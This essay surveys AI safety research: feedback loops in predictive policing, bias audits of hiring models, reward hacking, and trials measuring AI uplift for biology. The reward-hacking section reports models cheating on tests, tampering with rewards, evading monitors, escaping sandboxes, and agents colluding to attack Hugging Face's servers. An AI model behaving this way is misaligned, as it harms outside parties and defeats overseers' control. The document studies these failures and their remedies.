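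*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less crude rule, under which the patrol chooses a district at random in proportion to its records. The paper compares this to drawing a coloured ball from an urn to pick the district, then adding another ball of that colour if the patrol finds a crime. If crime is equal in both districts, their long-run shares of patrols depend on chance and on the starting records. In the example, the first district's share would on average stay at 60%, and nothing would pull it back towards the correct 50%. Even a slight difference in crime makes the outcome worse. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, although its fair share is only about 52%.

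Ensign and colleagues then used data on drug crime in Oakland, California. One pair of districts started with 609 and 7 recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use justified sending 61% of patrols to the first district, but the simulated system eventually sent all of them there. Calls from residents reduced the error because they come in regardless of where the police patrol, but they did not eliminate it. The effect also appeared in simulations of PredPol, a commercial product then used in Los Angeles.

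Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some incidents out of the data that the software learns from. If patrols spend 90% of their days in district A and 10% in district B, the system should drop 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. When crime is equal, the two districts then contribute equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. This worked in the simulations and required no access to PredPol's inner workings. However, it relies on the generous assumption that discovered and reported incidents track true crime rates. The researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies between areas, in which case the remedy might fail.

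The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes how tools trained on past hiring can reproduce an old imbalance and then learn from the result. Risk scores are open to a similar problem, because a court learns whether someone reoffends only if it releases them, just as hiring software learns only from the people an employer hires. Such loops can make a present harm last, even if the software never improves.

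### Audits of hiring tools

Hiring now provides some of the best evidence about automated decisions. The largest study of real outcomes, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the applicants played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose software then recommended some of them to the employer.

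US guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues tested individual positions and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of those with enough data. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. The overall ratio didn't show this because jobs with small gaps offset jobs with large ones.

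They also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. No single employer could have noticed this harm. When employers buy from the same vendor, one unfavourable assessment can count against an applicant at several companies.

The pymetrics models predate the use of language models in recruitment. Researchers usually audit language models for hiring bias by submitting identical applications under different names, as economists have long done with human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications with typically Black and typically white names. The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the white names for an interview 2.12 percentage points more often. The gap was 1.6 points in an earlier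 field experiment at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black ones, by up to 3 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training changed the direction of the bias, and they consider neither direction fair.

How much bias an audit finds also depends on how realistic the audit is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took simple hiring tests in which instructions to ignore race and gender had worked, and added ordinary details such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the instructions, the models then favoured Black and female candidates, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning,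 so a manager who read it would not have noticed the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in job adverts led freely downloadable models to favour non-white candidates, whereas language about cultural fit put the same candidates at a disadvantage.

The most recent evidence on leading models is more reassuring, though limited. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage data were not.

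When Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on candidates who were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equally, and 89% of the time they described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties may simply reflect otherwise identical applications. The researchers therefore relied on comparisons in which candidates also differed in quality, where the models said unprompted that they were being tested only 2% of the time. In those comparisons, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference the researchers measured.

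These results conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, minimal prompts, while Karvonen and Marks found bias when they added the details a real employer would include. A good result with minimal prompts is weak evidence that a model will do well with realistic ones. An employer who changes the model, the advert or the instructions would need to test again.

### Legal duties and their dates

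Laws on these tools are coming slowly. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The pymetrics data show that an audit can still miss discrimination if the law lets a vendor report only averages across all jobs.

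The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Their providers must assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements and monitor it after release. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime, but a rejected applicant will find it harder to prove a case without the records that the Act will require.

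### What research offers and how well it works

Audits are good at finding problems, but auditors depend on others to fix them. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and its own researchers had published an analysis finding no cause for concern. Outsiders found the affected positions only because the company gave them the data and agreed not to restrict or veto their work.

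Documentation makes such checks easier to repeat. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* proposes that employers score the vocabulary of the job advert, test the model with invented candidates, flag any ratio below 0.8, and write up the results for regulators. This procedure has not yet been shown to reduce discrimination at a real company.

The largest measured improvement came from changing the model itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about different groups and took the difference between the averages as a direction associated with race or gender. While the model judged an application, they shifted its numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every case, and typically to under 1%. It also worked when the only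 clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names would not have hidden. The change slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by at most 3.7% for the models they describe. The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so an employer who rents a closed model over the internet cannot use it.

An appeal can catch individual errors that don't show up in group averages. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of the matches in a sample of 400 cases were wrong. A defendant who could see his court file would be the person most likely to notice a mistake like that in it. ProPublica pointed out, however, that defendants could not see how COMPAS arrived at its scores. Even with full disclosure, someone held in jail because of a prediction could not prove that he would have stayed out of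 trouble.

Participatory design involves the people a system will affect before anyone builds it. It can give defendants, victims and residents of heavily policed districts a say in which errors matter most, but it cannot reconcile incompatible standards. The benefit is hard to measure, and no single error rate can capture it, because the participants help decide what counts as success.

### Whether this work is AI safety

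People who reserve the term "AI safety" for accidents and catastrophe can reasonably object to including this work, because COMPAS did not malfunction or escape anyone's control. Northpointe chose one standard of fairness, its critics preferred another, and no advance in engineering could have satisfied both sides. Research on which standard to choose belongs at least as much to law and political philosophy as to computer science.

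The objection is much weaker for the rest of the work. A score that meets its formal requirement and still does harm has what Russell and colleagues called a validity problem in 2015. A patrol system that learns from its own decisions can go wrong even when people agree on values. Under the broad definition, research that prevents such harms is AI safety, although *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that papers on ethics and on safety rarely engage with each other.

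The methods overlap as well. Anyone testing a model for dangerous behaviour also has to ask whether it can tell a test from real use, and whether its written reasoning reveals why it acted. Developers have studied and prioritised racial and gender bias for years, yet a few sentences about company culture brought it back. Karvonen and Marks worry about how many less closely studied faults would pass the same simple tests.

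## Reward hacking: from a boat-racing game to an attack on a real company

Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again. This was only a textbook example when Russell and colleagues used it in 2015, and they put systems that manipulate their own reward on their list of long-term problems. Reward hacking occurred in a video game in 2016, and in July 2026 about 700 agents attacked a real company's servers while trying to cheat on a test.

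### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought such extreme scenarios could make the debate needlessly speculative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* instead described five problems in ordinary machine learning that researchers could already study by experiment, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

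| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
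| Safe exploration | Learning means trying things, and some are dangerous | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The surroundings differ from those in training | Use office methods on a factory floor |

Amodei and colleagues expected these challenges to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important work. If so, research on present systems would also be useful for advanced ones. They pointed to three trends that could make accidents worse: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and systems that act on the world directly instead of advising a person.

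Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes and is not just a series of careless mistakes. A cleaning robot sees only part of the office, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. A designer who notices that good cleaning uses up bleach may reward the robot for using it, and the robot may then pour bleach down the drain. Any score also has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a computer, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with it. They thought such tampering was especially hard to avoid. They wrote that in the simple systems of 2016, developers could often correct reward hacking before it did much harm.

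*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases, looking for aspects that existing frameworks had missed. One gap is that the 2016 framework sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it has no category for accidents in which staff notice a warning but fail to pass it on.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting three targets as they reappeared.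 It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to its goal. Developers do this because an agent that earns nothing until the finish may never get there by trial and error. One form of shaping avoids the problem. Let Φ(s) be a number that rises as position s gets closer to the finish, and let a move from s to s′ earn

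Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

in the simplest version. A boat that sails in a circle then earns exactly nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. CoastRunners never takes points back, so every lap of the lagoon was profit. The remedy works for a race because anyone can measure the distance to the finish. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a half-written program is to being good software.

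Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, including having the agent learn from human players and asking people to judge its attempts. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Human feedback became a common way to train language models, but it created a new measure that a model could exploit.

### Why a rising score can hide a worse result

People cannot judge every answer a language model gives during training, so they compare a limited number, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model's score is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for what people think. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being reliable once somebody makes it a target.

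Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its ratings the gold score. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

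In one set of experiments they used best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means stronger optimisation. They expressed its strength as the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n selection this is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

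R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the true score rises at first and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back at zero when d is 10. Someone who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop at either point. These numbers merely illustrate the shape. A d of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10.

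Random error in the proxy would not by itself produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that the proxy rates 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores brings only half the apparent gain, but it never makes them worse on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violates these assumptions or some other effect is at work. One plausible effect is that the proxy rewards a feature that improves answers only up to a point. If people prefer answers of 300 words to answers of 100 because they contain more detail, a proxy may learn that longer is better and reward 3,000 words of padding.

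Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. Under reinforcement learning the curve had a different form, d(α − β log d). Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL divergence, to keep the model close to where it started, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Stopping early is hard in practice, because finding the peak requires the expensive human judgements that the proxy was meant to replace.

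This early result came from GPT-3 models, with a machine in place of human judges. Later work found the same pattern in newer methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic fit, although it used the judgement of another AI model, GPT-4, as the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies often took the proxy as given. Its theory treats the amount of preference data and the permitted distance from the starting model as separate budgets, but accurate scaling laws remain a goal for later work.

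### Models that cheat on tests

In coding, the proxy is often a program that runs tests on the finished code. A model can pass by writing good code, by writing the expected answers directly into the code, or by interfering with the tests. MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that current agents often cheat, sometimes while citing the instruction that forbids it. Several of its sources report that the cheating takes more steps than it used to. In one study, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

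Cheating also distorts the measurements that forecasts depend on. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating, and it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

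| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the two ends of the range. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, while 270 hours would mean it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The standard rule may underrate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting shortcuts as successes measures the model's skill at cheating as well as at the job. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust and relied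 on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since a company that detects and reports cheating would probably notice worse tendencies too. By the same reasoning, a later model that cheated much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Anthropic appears to have made some progress. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's own evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rates of any model compared, but still cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems in one condition and 20% in another.

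### Whether the habit spreads

A model that edits its tests may have learned only a bad programming habit. It would be more dangerous if the same training taught it to pursue high scores by any available means. In 2026, Anthropic examined this by deliberately training a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

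What Hacker-Opus learned did spread beyond the original tasks, but the model still behaved well in evaluations without a clear grader. The researchers concluded that it seeks reward within the task at hand and has no general wish to do harm. That is better than a model that misbehaves everywhere, but it makes testing harder, because such a model could pass a safety test that consists of an ordinary conversation and misbehave only when a task is scored. Anthropic built this model on purpose, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces it.

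### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each task, the agent must exploit a given weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full ability. It intended them to work alone and without internet access.

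Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

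On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave a message where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and looked for a way to cheat that would help them all. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

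Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded instead that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a shortcut for producing the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had also read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they hoped to find clues about it in records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but agrees that many agents carried on for days after finding the correct flag because they expected this check.

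OpenAI's version of the test did not perform the check, so the shortcut would have been enough, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI's report uses the boat race to illustrate the history of reward hacking, and the behaviour it describes developed in a similar way. During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code. Training then reinforced the cheating, just as the game's points had reinforced circling. But some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Reward within the task, which explained Hacker-Opus's behaviour, cannot easily explain this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it had taught agents to work together. The five problems of 2016 all concern a single system, and none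 of them covers agents that adopt each other's goals.

METR found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. One first reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then treated another agent's "GO" as permission. A few agents refused and left.

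METR's account has weaknesses, most of which METR itself lists. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and found that its summaries were often biased in favour of the agents in the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries, though all the cases METR found were small tests. METR's remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on what OpenAI said.

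### Other breaches and the pauses in training

Anthropic was also affected. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Claude models began attacking outside systems on three occasions during an evaluation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning and planned to invite METR to review the incidents.

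In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. It did so because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run, which was still on hold on 26 August.

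In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to reach the live internet and to communicate with agents they should have been cut off from, though none was trivial to use without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

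The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during training and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a review earlier that year, METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

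### Remedies and their measured effect

The largest reported improvement came from safeguards that OpenAI already had. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the attack rate more than a hundredfold. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of misbehaviour, and a low rate can still produce multiple attacks when tens of thousands of agents run at once. It would also give little protection if one agent in 10,000 attacked and the rest followed its example.

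Monitoring addresses that danger, because one alert can lead staff to stop the whole run. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which scans the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to detect this type of behaviour. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Detection also did not help the first time. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those findings were. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security.

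Other remedies change the training itself. When a monitor catches a model cheating, developers can either discard the attempt, which researchers call screening, or penalize it with a lower reward. *Steering RL training* found that penalties reduced reward hacking more than screening did at every level of monitor accuracy. With less accurate monitors, however, penalties did more damage to the model's coding, presumably because they also punished honest work. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. One would expect this from Gao and colleagues' curve, because a monitor that affects the reward becomes part of the proxy.

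A stranger approach is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may or should cheat, then leave that instruction out afterwards. They hope the model will connect cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. *Steering RL training* found that the method gave only modest protection, which varied a good deal between runs, and that it somewhat reduced performance. Anthropic adds that an effective prompt is hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that common interventions can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it, so that it still appears when particular triggers are present.

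OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, though it has not published a measured effect. Rewarding a model for stopping honestly gives it less reason to cheat. If success earns 1 and both failure and giving up earn 0, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating successfully is worth pursuing. If an honest stop earns 0.3, cheating is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 30%. But the same reward would also lead a model to abandon a difficult, solvable task that it had a 20% chance of completing. Developers would need to reward stopping only on impossible tasks, and they do not always know which tasks are impossible, as when ExploitGym's designers included some by accident.

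## Help with biological weapons: measuring a danger before it causes harm

No biological attack made possible by AI is known, so researchers cannot count such attacks the way OpenAI could count the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They can, however, measure uplift in advance, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task compared with other tools. If language models gave untrained people a lot of uplift in laboratory work, more people could make a biological weapon. The danger is a typical medium-term problem because it is close enough to present systems for researchers to study, but the worst harm has not happened.

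### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours each weekday over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

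The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.79 between the two rates.

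Nine successes are very few to draw conclusions from. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18, which would have looked like a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's rate held at 6.6%, that range corresponds to between about one and thirteen successes in the AI group. The main result is therefore compatible with AI considerably reducing novices' success rate and with AI more than doubling it.

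Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would finish. Mid-2025 models clearly did not help that many novices finish in eight weeks. But the forecasters had also predicted 12% for the internet group, and the ratio between their two figures, 2.25, is still inside the confidence interval. They underestimated how hard the work was, but may have been right about how much AI helps. According to Hong and colleagues, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require roughly 300 people in each group.

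Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this type by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other results also favored the AI group. In the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although the steps are not independent evidence, since someone who is ahead at one tends to be ahead at the next. The most plausible interpretation is that these models helped a little.

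### Why written tests show larger effects

The effect is much larger on written problems than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on eight sets of written problems relevant to biosecurity. The 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, and its lower end is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval. Expert scores existed for four of the sets, and on three of those the novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to produce statistically significant results.

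The two figures measure different things. A written problem tests whether someone can find the right answer, whereas laboratory work also requires steady hands and the ability to tell whether a sample looks healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching it than after reading about it. Novices are also bad at spotting mistakes. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, which an expert might have noticed. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to order the right materials.

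Some novices may have used the models badly. Zhang found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Partial help is also harder to detect in long procedures. Suppose a job has two stages, and AI raises the pass rate for the first from 50% to 80% but leaves the second at 10%. The share of people who finish then rises from 5% to 8%. That is a large relative improvement, but among 77 people it means about six successes instead of four, a difference that a trial of this size could not distinguish from luck. A written test with a separate score for the first stage would easily detect the improvement there.

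The laboratory trial could therefore understate the danger from more skilled users or newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case. It could also overstate what a novice could do alone, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

Anthropic has tested more expert users. In an exercise described in its *System Card* (9 June 2026), six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All six pairs used Mythos 5, the company's most capable model at the time. Three pairs included an expert in plant disease, but two of the other three outperformed all of them. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working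 days without AI.

Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model can replace rare expertise, but it comes from only six pairs. If the ranking had been random, pairs without an expert would have taken the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). No pair worked without AI, so the graders had to estimate the time saved. The pairs also produced only written plans. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot test whether the model's biological designs would work.

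### Capability thresholds

Developers have to decide what to do with a new model before anyone can settle such questions. Several use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's safety policy each have two thresholds for biology and chemistry. Both companies also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

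| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | *Critical*: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Anthropic | *CB-1*: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | *CB-2*: the model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |

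OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and says it will halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Comparing every model with a fixed 2021 baseline makes gradual increases in risk easier to detect. If each new model helped novices 20% more than the one before, no single release would look alarming next to its predecessor, but after five releases the help would have grown by a factor of about 2.5. A fixed baseline doesn't determine how much help is too much, however. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 50 in 1,000 novices would succeed with the old tools, an uplift of 1.4 would raise that to 70, and the definition doesn't specify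 whether 20 more people count as "meaningful".

### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Because the thresholds are vague and the evidence is thin, companies have applied safeguards without first proving that a model is dangerous. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 explains that Anthropic released the model in 2025 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift its policy was meant to guard against. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its next models could help people with no scientific background create dangerous biological agents. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI likewise could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical threshold.

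In its June card, Anthropic still treats Mythos 5 as meeting the CB-1 definition, which covers known weapons, as a precaution. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model meets that definition, but the model can save even experts substantial time. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, which covers novel weapons, but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, tended to propose complicated designs and sometimes went ahead with plans after detecting a flaw in them. Even so, Anthropic thinks the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success. The company rates the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

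Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reaches the same two conclusions about the successor, Mythos 5.1. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and, "with some uncertainty", that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Cheaper models are also becoming more capable in this area. In June Anthropic considered the uplift from its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 limited, but its *Transparency Hub* records that the company treats the next version, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

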